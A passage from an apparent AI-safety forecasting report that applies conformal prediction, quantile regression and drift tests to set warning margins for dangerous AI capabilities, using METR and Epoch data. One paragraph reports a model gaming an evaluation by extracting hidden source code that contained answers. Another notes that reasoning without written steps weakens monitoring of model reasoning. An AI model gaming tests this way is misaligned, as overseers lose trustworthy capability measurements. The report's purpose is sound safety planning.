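- 0.9 × (lateness − margin) if the lateness exceeds the margin
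- 0.1 × (margin − lateness) otherwise

With a 10-month margin, a lateness of 14 months gives a loss of 3.6, while a lateness of 6 months gives a loss of 0.4. The weights behind these losses can also represent how bad it is for safeguards to come late or early, which helps in choosing the coverage level.

The earlier record of 19 errors shows why minimising this loss finds a quantile. Lengthening the margin by a month adds 0.1 to the total loss for every error the margin already covers and subtracts 0.9 for every error it doesn't. A margin between 17 and 20 months covers 17 errors and misses two, so an extra month adds 1.7 and subtracts 1.8. Beyond 20 months, an extra month adds 1.8 and subtracts only 0.9. The total loss is therefore lowest at 20 months, where it is 30.7, compared with 31.0 at 17 months and 36.1 at 26 months.

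To make the margin depend on the horizon, the developer replaces the single number with a line or curve and chooses its parameters to minimise the total loss. For the nine forecasts above, the best straight line is:

margin = 0.6 × forecast wait − 3 months

This gives margins of 0.6 months for a six-month forecast, 11.4 months for a 24-month forecast and 25.8 months for a 48-month forecast. The line passes through the forecasts with waits of 10 and 30 months and lies above the other seven, so it covers all nine. But its coverage of a new forecast is only about 80%. If the developer drew the best line above ten exchangeable forecasts, these nine and the new one, it would typically touch two of them. The new forecast has about a two in ten chance of being one of those two, and if it is, the line fitted to the other nine will probably pass below it.

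Quantile regression therefore has no general coverage guarantee with limited data. The developer chose the curve so that 90% of past errors would fall below it, so the fact that they do isn't evidence that 90% of future errors will. *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) proves that linear quantile regression can cover less than intended even when the true relationship is linear and the errors follow a bell curve. The shortfall grows with the number of input variables. In simulations from *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (2025), a model with 90 inputs and 300 data points missed more than twice as often as intended.

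### Conformalized quantile regression

Romano and colleagues correct the fitted curve with the ranking rule from split conformal prediction. Their main version gives an interval with two ends, but they also prove a one-sided guarantee, which is the kind a warning date needs. For lateness, the method has five steps:

1. Split the past forecasts into a fitting set and a calibration set.
2. Use the fitting set to fit a quantile curve that gives a provisional margin for any forecast wait.
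3. For each forecast in the calibration set, subtract the provisional margin from the actual lateness. A positive result means the margin was too short.
4. Sort these excesses and take the one at rank k, where n now counts only the forecasts in the calibration set.
5. Add that excess to the provisional margin for the new forecast. If it is negative, the margin gets shorter.

Suppose the line above is the provisional margin, and nine further forecasts have excesses of −9, −7, −6, −4, −3, −1, 0, 2 and 5 months. For 90% coverage, k is 9, so the developer adds the ninth-smallest excess, five months, to the margin at every horizon. The margin rises from 11.4 to 16.4 months for a 24-month forecast, and from 25.8 to 30.8 months for a 48-month forecast.

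The ranking argument applies to excesses as well as latenesses, so with exchangeable forecasts the coverage guarantee holds even if the curve fits badly. A better fit mainly shortens the margins. On eleven standard datasets, Romano and colleagues found that uncorrected neural networks with a 90% target covered 88.5% of outcomes on average. Corrected networks covered 90.05%, with intervals about a third shorter than those from ordinary split conformal prediction with a neural network.

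The guarantee still holds only on average, so a margin could cover nearly every short-range forecast and too few long-range ones. *Conformalized Survival Analysis* (Candès, Lei and Ren, 2021) addresses a related problem, predicting the earliest time an event is likely to happen. It proves that, without further assumptions, a method that guarantees coverage for every kind of case must usually give a bound of zero. Here, a bound of zero would mean having safeguards ready today. A developer can instead keep separate records for forecasts of under and over 18 months, as it could for separate fields.

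The method also needs more data than ranking ratios does, because the forecasts used to fit the curve can't also be used to correct it. The correction alone takes at least nine forecasts for a 90% margin. Only three forecasts of hazardous capabilities are public, so ratios are the more realistic choice for dates. Quantile regression is more practical for test scores, where researchers have thousands of results.

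### Benchmark scores and compute

Zhang and colleagues used about 5,000 existing results and evaluated more than 2,000 further model checkpoints (saved versions of models), covering 2022 to 2026. They wanted to know what score a developer could expect to reach with a given amount of pre-training compute, the computing power for a model's main training run, after the usual further training. For each of six benchmarks they fitted a 0.98-quantile curve, which 98% of models with the same compute should score below. The curve is S-shaped:

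q(z) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + bz))

Here z is the base-10 logarithm of compute, y₀ is the lowest score on the curve, and y₀ + L is its ceiling. a and b set the position and steepness of the rise. Zhang and colleagues fitted y₀, L, a and b with a slightly smoothed pinball loss.

They chose a high quantile rather than the best score at each level of compute because the best score depends on how many models people submit, and one odd model can determine it. One small model based on Llama 3.2 1B scored 83% on the reasoning benchmark BBH, while the next best model with the same base scored 36%.

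To test whether the curves held up over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They fitted a curve to each of the first three periods and tested it on the next period.

| Benchmark | Attainable score at 10²⁴ operations | Coverage in the next period |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 70.0% | Within 2 points of target |
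| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42.4% | Within 2 points of target |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 56.3% | Within 2 points of target |
| MUSR (multi-step reasoning) | 53.5% | Within 2 points of target |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | Somewhat too low in the earliest test |
| MATH Level 5 (competition problems) | 53.9% | Too low, especially in the earliest test |

The scores in the table come from curves fitted without splitting the data by period. On MATH Level 5, newer models exceeded the old curve more often than intended, because models could reach higher scores with the same compute. In a separate analysis, even for models with a fixed size of 13 billion parameters, the estimated 0.98 quantile of scores rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end.

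The target miss rate was only 2%, so an error of two percentage points that lowered coverage from 98% to 96% would double the number of misses. The largest errors also occurred mostly at medium to high compute, which would matter for a hazardous threshold that only large models can reach.

The main test also avoids extrapolation, the hardest part of forecasting a threshold. Zhang and colleagues tested each curve only where the two periods' compute ranges overlapped. A curve that is reliable in that range can still be wrong for a training run ten times larger than any before it. Their results support using such a curve to estimate what other developers can achieve with familiar amounts of compute more than using it to predict the capabilities of a model trained with record compute.

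A developer could add a conformal correction to the curve, but the models would have to be exchangeable. Many share a base model, so the correction would rest on far fewer independent observations than there are models. In early 2025 alone, the leaderboard data included 197 models based on Llama 3 8B.

### From a score to the compute needed

To find the lowest compute at which a threshold score s becomes attainable, the developer solves the curve for z:

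z = [ln((s − y₀) / (y₀ + L − s)) − a] / b

The compute is then 10ᶻ operations. Suppose the threshold is a score of 70%, with the invented values y₀ = 0.1, L = 0.8, a = −36 and b = 1.5. The fraction inside the logarithm is 0.6/0.2 = 3, so z is 24.73 and the compute is 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations.

If a conformal correction raises the curve by five points, the uncorrected curve needs to reach only 65%, and the compute at the crossing falls to 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. If training compute grows fivefold a year, the crossing could come 3.6 months earlier. The same correction shifts the crossing much more near the ceiling, where the curve is nearly flat.

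| Threshold score | Compute from original curve | Compute after 5-point correction | Difference in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 months |
| 88% | 2.8 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 15.1 months |

The original curve levels off at 90%, so it never reaches a threshold of 90% or more. Models may still reach such a threshold, given how far the attainable mathematics score rose for models of a fixed size. A developer with a threshold this high needs a harder test or a different forecasting method.

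The first model to cross the threshold will also tend to do so before the curve does. By definition, about 2% of models score above the 0.98-quantile curve. If developers independently train 50 models at a given level of compute, the chance that at least one scores above the curve is 64%. A regulator concerned with the first dangerous model anywhere should therefore use a higher quantile or build its error record from first crossings.

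### Thresholds not yet crossed

When no model has crossed a threshold yet, the developer knows only that the time from the forecast to the crossing will be longer than the time elapsed so far. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients are still alive at the end of a study, and they call such observations censored.

The basic ranking method enters the largest lateness still possible, which amounts to assuming that the crossing happens today. This is safe but can make the margin much too long. In an example from Candès and colleagues, the time to the event and the time under observation both follow exponential distributions. If the average observation lasts a quarter of the average time to the event, this approach gives a lower bound only one-fifth as long as the correct one.

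They get a longer bound by using only cases observed for long enough. In terms of forecasts, the simplest version works like this:

1. Choose a cutoff, such as 24 months, without looking at the outcomes used to calculate the bound.
2. Keep every forecast made at least 24 months ago and drop all the others, including those whose thresholds models have already crossed.
3. Record the actual wait for each forecast kept, or 24 months if the crossing took longer or has not happened.
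4. Sort the waits and take the one at rank α(n + 1), rounded down, counting from the shortest.

The result is a lower bound on the wait for a new crossing, which directly gives a warning date. Suppose a developer has made 12 forecasts about similar thresholds (the figures are invented). It made nine of them at least 24 months ago, with recorded waits of 9, 11, 14, 17, 20, 23, 24, 24 and 24 months. Of the three more recent forecasts, two are still open, made 3 and 5 months ago, and a model crossed the threshold in the third after 4 months.

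| Coverage | Bound from the nine older forecasts | Bound from all 12, assuming open crossings happen today |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 months | 3 months |
| 80% | 11 months | 4 months |

The bound can never exceed the cutoff, so a higher cutoff allows longer bounds, but it leaves the developer with fewer forecasts to use. The developer can also account for what each forecast predicted by fitting a low quantile of the recorded waits and then correcting it as in conformalized quantile regression. *Conformalized survival analysis with adaptive cutoffs* (Gui, Hore and colleagues, 2022) lets the cutoff vary between cases, so a developer could use a lower one for a field it has only recently begun to forecast.

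In simulations with a 90% target, the method from Candès and colleagues came very close to 90% coverage. Standard survival models missed the target in most cases, and the simple approach covered far more than 90%. They also applied their method to 14,861 people with COVID-19, only 484 of whom had died, so it can work when most outcomes are still unknown. But a developer with nine forecasts can estimate far less than researchers with data on thousands of patients.

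The finite-sample guarantee requires the length of observation to be independent of both the wait and the characteristics of the case. For forecasts, the date of a forecast must therefore not help predict how long the crossing will take. Candès and colleagues note that a similar assumption can fail in medicine if a new treatment appears during a study, because patients who join later differ from earlier ones.

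Faster AI progress would break the assumption in the same way. In the example, the one recent crossing took only 4 months, less than any of the older ones. The 24-month cutoff excludes it from the calculation. If progress has sped up, the 9-month bound is probably too long and the safeguards will be late. The bound from all 12 forecasts includes the recent crossing, but it also assumes that the new forecast resembles the old ones.

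A weaker version of the assumption allows the length of observation to depend on known characteristics, such as whether a forecast concerns biology or cyber attack. The developer then gives more weight to the rarer kinds among the older forecasts. The guarantee becomes approximate and requires a good estimate of either these weights or the waits themselves. Weighting can't correct for the date of the forecast, because no forecast made this year has been open for 24 months, so the older forecasts include none from this year to give more weight to.

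## Testing whether past errors still predict the next one

A conformal margin keeps its stated coverage only if the past errors and the next one are exchangeable. Capabilities can still grow faster every year, as long as the forecasts keep missing by similar amounts. A method can be about six months late every time, but if it was accurate until 2024 and has been six months late ever since, its errors are not exchangeable.

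The 19-error record illustrates how larger errors would reduce coverage. Its 20-month margin, set for 90% coverage, is long enough for all but one of the 19 errors, a miss rate of 5%. If every future error is 6 months larger, the errors of 17, 20 and 26 months become 23, 26 and 32, so three exceed the margin, or 16%. If every error is 12 months larger, seven exceed it, or 37%.

Coverage can also fall if errors become more spread out, even when forecasts are no later on average. The 19 past errors average 7 months. If each were twice as far from that average, four of them would exceed the margin.

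### How scaling changes the errors

Exchangeability fails most simply when the growth rate changes. If progress speeds up, a trend fitted to the slow years gives too long a doubling time, so forecast dates are too late and coverage falls, most of all for distant thresholds. If the forecaster keeps refitting the trend, fast years will eventually make up most of the data and the forecasts will improve. But the record will then include the large errors from the transition, so margins will be longer than necessary and coverage will be above its stated level. A slowdown raises coverage immediately, because crossings come later than forecast.

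A new training method can cause a sudden jump in capabilities as well as a faster rate of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress. On three of them, the best fit was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. A jump like this makes capabilities arrive sooner, so forecasts already open at the time are more likely to be too late. Forecasts made afterwards start from the new level, so only the faster rate can still make them late. Coverage therefore drops sharply for one group of forecasts and then partly recovers.

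The faster rate may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* attributes it largely to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. Companies could expand this training quickly while it used little of their computing power. The post predicts that progress will return to its older, slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once the training uses a sizeable share. Forecasts fitted to 2024 and 2025 would then give dates that are too early, and coverage would rise. Results from 2026 have so far gone the other way.

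Forecasts based on training compute miss the gains from extra computation while a model answers, so models cross thresholds earlier than forecast and coverage falls. Using the same fixed budget for this computation in the forecast and the test may keep the errors exchangeable and preserve the margin's coverage at that budget, but an attacker with a larger budget could still cross the threshold well before the recorded date. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per task in its main set of cyber tasks, to keep results comparable over time. In its larger simulated attacks, it allowed 100 million tokens and judged that performance would probably still improve beyond that, especially for recent models.

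The next model to cross a threshold will often be larger than any model in the record. If extra compute brings smaller gains at that scale than it did for earlier models, the crossing comes later than forecast and coverage rises, while larger gains lower coverage. Ho and colleagues suspect that algorithmic progress also depends on scale, but they had too little data to test this. Forecasts beyond the known range will probably be more erratic, which lowers coverage even if they are right on average. Even without extrapolation, the curves that Zhang and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores had their largest coverage errors mostly at medium to high compute.

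AI systems now also speed up the research that produces their successors. METR's evaluators spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the comparison period is March 2024 to October 2025, when progress was already fast. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other labs. The table shows how late a 24-month forecast would be if it assumed the old pace but progress was faster throughout.

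| Pace compared with forecast | Actual wait | Lateness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 21.8 months | 2.2 months |
| 1.4 times | 17.1 months | 6.9 months |
| 2 times | 12.0 months | 12.0 months |
| 2.9 times | 8.3 months | 15.7 months |

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily narrow the range. METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Acceleration driven by AI assistance is a worse cause of late forecasts than an ordinary change of pace, after which errors settle at a new level that forecasters can measure from a new record. If better models keep speeding up research, each error tends to be larger than the last, and coverage keeps falling even if the record is recent.

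Threshold crossings are also hard to date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Coverage rises when forecasters learn from their errors. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave two doubling times for the length of task that models can complete: seven months over the long run, and possibly four months in 2024. The best model in February 2025 had a time horizon of one hour. At the slower rate, models would reach 16 hours in June 2027, and at the faster rate in June 2026. Claude Mythos Preview probably reached it in April 2026, so switching to the faster rate would have made the forecast 2 months late instead of 14. A developer that made the switch but kept a 14-month margin from its old errors would have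 been ready a year too early, which is safe but wasteful. Learning and acceleration can also cancel out for a while, so coverage can look right by accident.

Errors on ordinary benchmarks may not transfer to hazardous abilities either. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures, which are mostly about programming and mathematics. Companies have deliberately targeted these fields, and a computer can check the answers. A fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A margin based on coding tests could therefore be too long for laboratory biology, which would raise coverage there. Cyber attack is closer to coding, so errors should transfer better. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields but very different time horizons. This difference matters less for a margin, because a forecaster can start from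 the current level in each field.

Transfer can also fail in the dangerous direction, when a capability arrives sooner than forecast. *Think Fast*, a study of how well models solve problems without writing out any reasoning, used data up to April 2026 to predict that they could handle problems that take people 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. This ability matters for safety because developers monitor models partly by reading their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Even at the lower limit of 8 minutes, Astra passed the 7-minute mark about 16 months before the start of 2028. The estimate is rough because Astra got almost everything right on ten of the benchmarks, so the researchers added ten imaginary harder ones and assumed that it would score zero on them. Without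 these, the estimate was two and a half hours.

### Evidence that progress has sped up

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of this apparent acceleration comes from the tasks changing in January 2026, which steepened the trend by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. The 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 129 to 211 days before the revision and 107 to 161 days after it, so the two intervals overlap.

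METR later fixed a mistake in its statistical model, which lowered recent time horizons by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, so with a doubling time of 131 days it delays a recorded crossing by about six weeks. The trend barely changed, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* now puts the doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days, with an interval of 104 to 158.

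The test is also running out of suitable tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks took people between one and four hours, the range that separated the best models of 2025. METR's revised collection has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest.

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored the model's frequent cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. A developer that had forecast when a model would cross a 24-hour threshold could not tell whether this one had.

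Epoch AI's capability scale avoids relying on a single set of tasks. Ho and colleagues give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predict the model's score as:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the capability and difficulty values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models tested on both old and new benchmarks connect them on a single scale, which can therefore continue after a benchmark becomes too easy.

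One test for acceleration fits two connected straight lines to the capabilities of the best models over time, estimating the date of the break as part of the fit. It raises an alarm if the second line is at least twice as steep as the first. On real data, the break came in April 2024, when growth rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This was a 1.95-fold increase, just below the alarm threshold. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar acceleration in the same month and a smaller one, of 40%, in METR's time horizons in October 2024.

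In simulations with moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. It also raised an alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration, so an alarm would multiply the odds of a real acceleration by at most 2.6 (1/0.38), even if the method never missed one. The estimated size of an acceleration can depend on where the analyst puts the break. According to *Over eight months of progress in two*, Anthropic's growth rate on this scale rose 1.86-fold with a break at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28-fold with a break at the next version, Claude Opus 4.6.

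A forecast can remain fairly accurate through an acceleration. Ho and colleagues extrapolated the trend from September 2024, just as reasoning models were arriving, because this was close to the worst possible time to make a forecast. Over the following year, their forecast was only slightly too low.

AISI's cyber results show that a trend can fit past data well and still miss the next models. AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The trend looked stable until Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded it. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI could not measure how far its ability extended beyond them.

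A newer version of the same model later completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks. It succeeded in six of ten attempts at one and three of ten at the other, which no model had completed before. A model that has already failed a test can therefore cross the threshold after an update, with no new release to date the crossing.

### A back-test on METR's time horizons

A simple rule lets a forecaster compare stated and achieved coverage on real data. Each time a model sets a new record, the forecaster calculates the average doubling time since GPT-2 in February 2019 and predicts that the record will be four times as long after two more periods of that length.

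GPT-4, for example, had a time horizon of 4 minutes in March 2023, 100 times GPT-2's 2.4 seconds. That is 6.64 doublings in 49 months, or 7.4 months per doubling. A 16-minute horizon was two doublings away, so the forecast wait was 14.8 months. The first model to pass 16 minutes was o1-preview, after 18 months, so the lateness was 14.8 − 18 = −3.2 months.

The table applies this rule to the current estimates from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For the oldest models, it uses METR's original figures, as listed in *AI Doubling Rate*. Waits are counted in months between release months.

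| Record model | Time horizon | Doubling time so far | Forecast wait | Actual wait | Lateness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | 8.9 seconds | 7.9 | 15.9 | 22 (GPT-3.5) | −6.1 |
| GPT-3.5, March 2022 | 36.3 seconds | 9.4 | 18.9 | 12 (GPT-4) | 6.9 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 4 minutes | 7.4 | 14.8 | 18 (o1-preview) | −3.2 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 6 minutes | 8.7 | 17.4 | 7 (o1) | 10.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 11 minutes | 7.9 | 15.8 | 8 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 7.8 |
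| o1-preview, September 2024 | 19 minutes | 7.5 | 15.1 | 7 (o3) | 8.1 |
| New Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 20 minutes | 7.6 | 15.2 | 6 (o3) | 9.2 |
| o1, December 2024 | 38 minutes | 7.1 | 14.2 | 8 (GPT-5) | 6.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 1 hour | 6.8 | 13.6 | 9 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 4.6 |
| o3, April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 6.4 | 12.8 | 10 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 2.8 |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 6.3 | 12.6 | 8 (Mythos Preview) | 4.6 |
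| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 3 hours 57 minutes | 6.5 | 12.9 | 5 (Mythos Preview) | 7.9 |

By the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, the forecaster had three errors. The third was not yet final, but its forecast date was only weeks away, so that forecast could be at most about a month late. A margin equal to the largest error, 6.9 months, had a stated coverage of three in four, or 75%. Of the nine forecasts from then on, five were more than 6.9 months late, so the achieved coverage was four in nine, or 44%.

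This is weaker evidence than it looks. If all 12 errors were exchangeable, there would still be a 16% chance (35/220) that at least five of the last nine would exceed the largest of the first three, because this happens whenever the first three all rank among the seven smallest.

The nine forecasts also cover only 23 months, and at most three of them, such as those from GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-5, have waits that don't overlap. Only one of those three exceeded the margin. The back-test is consistent with the other evidence of a change in 2024, but it could not establish one alone.

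The forecasts were less late after 2024, even though progress stayed fast, because the rule's doubling time fell from 8.7 months to 6.3 as the fast period entered the average. A forecaster who added the 10.4-month error to the record in December 2024 and used it as the new margin would have missed none of the remaining crossings.

No forecaster could have followed the rule before March 2025, when METR published its first estimates. Revisions to those estimates can also change the errors. In METR's original figures, o1 reached 41 minutes and GPT-5 reached 138, less than four times as long. On those figures, the crossing would have come with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and the o1 forecast would have been 3 months late instead of 6.2.

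Three later forecasts have no outcome because four times the records set by Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 would be roughly 21, 26 and 48 hours, and METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

### Looking for drift in a short record

A developer should start by listing the latenesses in time order. In the back-test, two of the first three are negative and none of the last nine is, which suggests that they are rising. A statistical test for a rising trend can measure the strength of this evidence, but with 20 errors it often misses a real change. If the errors are as scattered as those in the 19-error record and rise steadily by 6 months in total, the test detects the rise only about 24% of the time.

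Counting misses is even simpler. With a 10% miss rate, 20 forecasts should produce about two misses. Five or more would occur by chance only 4% of the time, so five is a reasonable threshold for an alarm. But if the true miss rate has risen to 16%, as in the example with errors 6 months larger, 20 forecasts would reach that threshold only 20% of the time. Three misses in a row are more suspicious, since such a run appears in under 2% of 20-forecast records at a 10% miss rate, but it appears in only 6% at a 16% miss rate. Runs can also mislead, because a single model can cause several misses. The first four of the nine later forecasts in the back-test were all misses, but o3 caused two of them.

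A rank test compares early errors with late ones. The developer ranks all the errors together, adds up the ranks of the early ones and calculates how often shuffling would give a total that low. The first three errors in the back-test have ranks 1, 2 and 7, totalling 10. There are 220 ways to choose three of the 12 ranks, and 11 of them total 10 or less, so the chance is 5%. That would be borderline evidence of a change if the forecasts were independent, but they overlap, so the evidence is weaker. With ten early and ten late errors, the test detects a 6-month increase about 45% of the time. If only the last five of 20 errors are larger, it detects the increase just over a third of the time.

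The 5% false-alarm rate of a rank test applies to one test planned in advance. A developer that repeats the test after every crossing will have more false alarms. A conformal test martingale avoids this by making a running series of bets against exchangeability. One simple version works like this:

1. Start with a capital of 1.
2. When a new error comes in, rank it among all the errors so far, including itself.
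3. If it is in the upper half, multiply the capital by 1.5. If it is in the lower half, multiply by 0.5. If it is exactly in the middle, leave the capital alone.
4. Raise an alarm if the capital ever reaches 20.

Under exchangeability, the new error is equally likely to fall in either half, so the bets are fair and the capital doesn't grow on average. The chance that the capital ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20, however often the developer checks. If errors are getting larger, the bets win more often than they lose and the capital tends to grow.

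In the back-test, the capital rises to 7.6 after the seventh error, which comes from the forecast made in October 2024. It then falls because the next four errors are smaller than most of the earlier ones, and it ends at 0.7. The bets come closest to raising an alarm in April 2025, a year after the break that Ho and colleagues found.

The table compares the methods on 20 errors, assuming the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with the same spread as the 19-error record. The betting starts after the first ten errors.

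| Method | Change to detect | False alarms | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trend in time order | Steady rise of 6 months in total | 5% | 24% |
| Five or more misses | All 20 errors 6 months larger | 4% | 20% |
| Three misses in a row | All 20 errors 6 months larger | 2% | 6% |
| Rank test | Last ten errors 6 months larger | 5% | 45% |
| Betting | Last ten errors 6 months larger | Under 1% | About 10% |

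Bolder bets would succeed more often, but they would lose most of the capital whenever an error falls in the lower half. The rank test would need about 50 errors for an 80% chance of detecting the 6-month increase. At four usable crossings a year, collecting them would take more than 12 years.

A developer that finds no significant change should therefore report how large a change it can't rule out. With ten early and ten late errors, the 95% interval for the difference between their averages extends almost 8 months in either direction. Even if the two averages are identical, future errors could be 6 months larger than the early ones, enough to triple the misses in the 19-error record.

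Capability measurements can give an earlier warning than threshold crossings, because every new model adds to them even if it crosses no threshold. The method that Ho and colleagues tested needed two to three months of simulated data to detect a doubling of the growth rate, while ten new crossings would take two and a half years. The method has a high rate of false alarms, but late safeguards are worse than early ones, so an alarm is still a good reason to stop relying on the stated coverage until new errors support it.

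## Adjusting the margin when errors drift

A developer that finds drift could discard its error record and start again, but at four usable crossings a year, it would wait more than two years for the nine errors that a 90% margin needs. Statisticians have developed several ways to adjust the old record instead. Each replaces exchangeability with another assumption, and most make the margin longer.

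Guaranteeing coverage at a given time requires some assumption about the data. Without one, as Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023) point out in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, the intervals would have to be infinitely wide. *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) proves a similar result for methods meant to keep the miss rate down at every point in time. Two histories can be identical up to today and then differ completely, so no finite margin is long enough for every possible future.

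### Giving recent errors more weight

If errors drift gradually, recent ones are probably a better guide to the next one. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, adapt the ranking rule by giving each past error a weight. With weights that fall by a constant factor λ, it works like this:

1. Give the newest error a weight of λ, the one before it λ², and so on. Give the next error, which nobody knows yet, a weight of 1.
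2. Divide every weight by the total, so that they add up to 1.
3. Treat the next error as infinitely large, sort all the errors by size and add up their weights from the smallest.
4. Use the first error at which the running total reaches 1 − α as the margin.

With λ = 1, this is the ordinary rule. Suppose the 19 errors in the earlier record occurred in this order, from oldest to newest:

0, −4, 3, −6, 5, 1, 8, −2, 2, 7, 4, 12, 6, 11, 9, 20, 14, 26, 17

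| λ | Weight of the next error | 80% margin | 90% margin | Highest coverage with a finite margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 14 months | 20 months | 95.0% |
| 0.95 | 7.8% | 20 months | 26 months | 92.2% |
| 0.9 | 11.4% | 26 months | None | 88.6% |

If weights fall 10% with each step back in time, the unknown next error always has more than 10% of the total weight, however many past errors the developer adds, so there is no finite 90% margin. If they fall 5% per step (λ = 0.95), a finite 90% margin needs at least 13 past errors, compared with nine under equal weights.

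The margins lengthen partly because the recent errors are large and partly because the next error has more weight. If the same errors had come in reverse order, shrinking over time, the 80% margin would be 14 months with λ = 0.95 and 12 months with λ = 0.9. Weighting therefore lengthens the margin a lot when errors grow but shortens it only a little when they shrink.

Barber and colleagues prove a limit on how much coverage drift can cost:

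coverage ≥ 1 − α − (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ)

The weight of past error i after step 2 is wᵢ. The distance dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of all the errors would change if error i swapped places with the next error. It is the largest difference in any event's probability between the original and swapped distributions, so it ranges from 0 for no change to 1 for no overlap. If the errors are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of error i and the next error. If the errors are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero, and weighting makes the margins larger without reducing coverage.

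Suppose a new training method changed the errors completely, and only the last five of the 19 errors came after it. Coverage could then fall by at most the total weight of the 14 older errors, which is 70 percentage points with equal weights and 47 with λ = 0.9. An 80% margin would therefore have guaranteed 10% coverage with equal weights and 33% with λ = 0.9. A developer that knows when the break happened can do better by dropping the 14 older errors and using the largest of the remaining five as the margin. That margin is 26 months, the same as the weighted 80% margin, and its coverage is five in six.

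The developer has to choose the weights, or the date of the break, without looking at the errors it will use. Measurements of AI capabilities could provide the date of a break independently of those errors.

When errors drift gradually, the formula's limit on the loss can be much larger than the real loss. Suppose errors follow a bell curve with the same spread as the 19-error record and grow by 0.3 months per crossing. The limit is 27 points with equal weights and 18 with λ = 0.9, but an unweighted 90% margin would lose about seven. The limit is larger because it has to cover the worst change of that size, and a steady drift is milder.

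The method worked well in tests with plenty of data. Barber and colleagues simulated 2,000 data points with gradual drift and aimed for 90% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction covered 83.8%, and the weighted version covered 88.8% with intervals 15% wider. On 3,444 records of Australian electricity transfers, weighting raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%. Barber and colleagues used λ = 0.99, which halves a weight about every 70 steps, so with only 19 errors the weights would be nearly equal.

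A developer without a finite margin can get one by assuming a shape for the largest errors. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) describes a method that fits a standard curve for extreme values to the largest calibration scores. The method's coverage guarantee needs further assumptions and holds only in the limit as the record grows. In the 19-error record, five errors exceed 11 months, by 6.8 months on average. If these excesses follow an exponential curve, the unweighted 99% margin is about 33 months. A curve with the same average but more very large values gives about 39 months, and five errors are too few to choose between the two curves.

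### Weighting for a known change in inputs

Sometimes a developer knows what has changed. Suppose 15 of its 19 past forecasts were about cyber attack and four about biology, but half of its future forecasts will be about biology. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) weights each past error by how common its kind of input will be, divided by how common it used to be.

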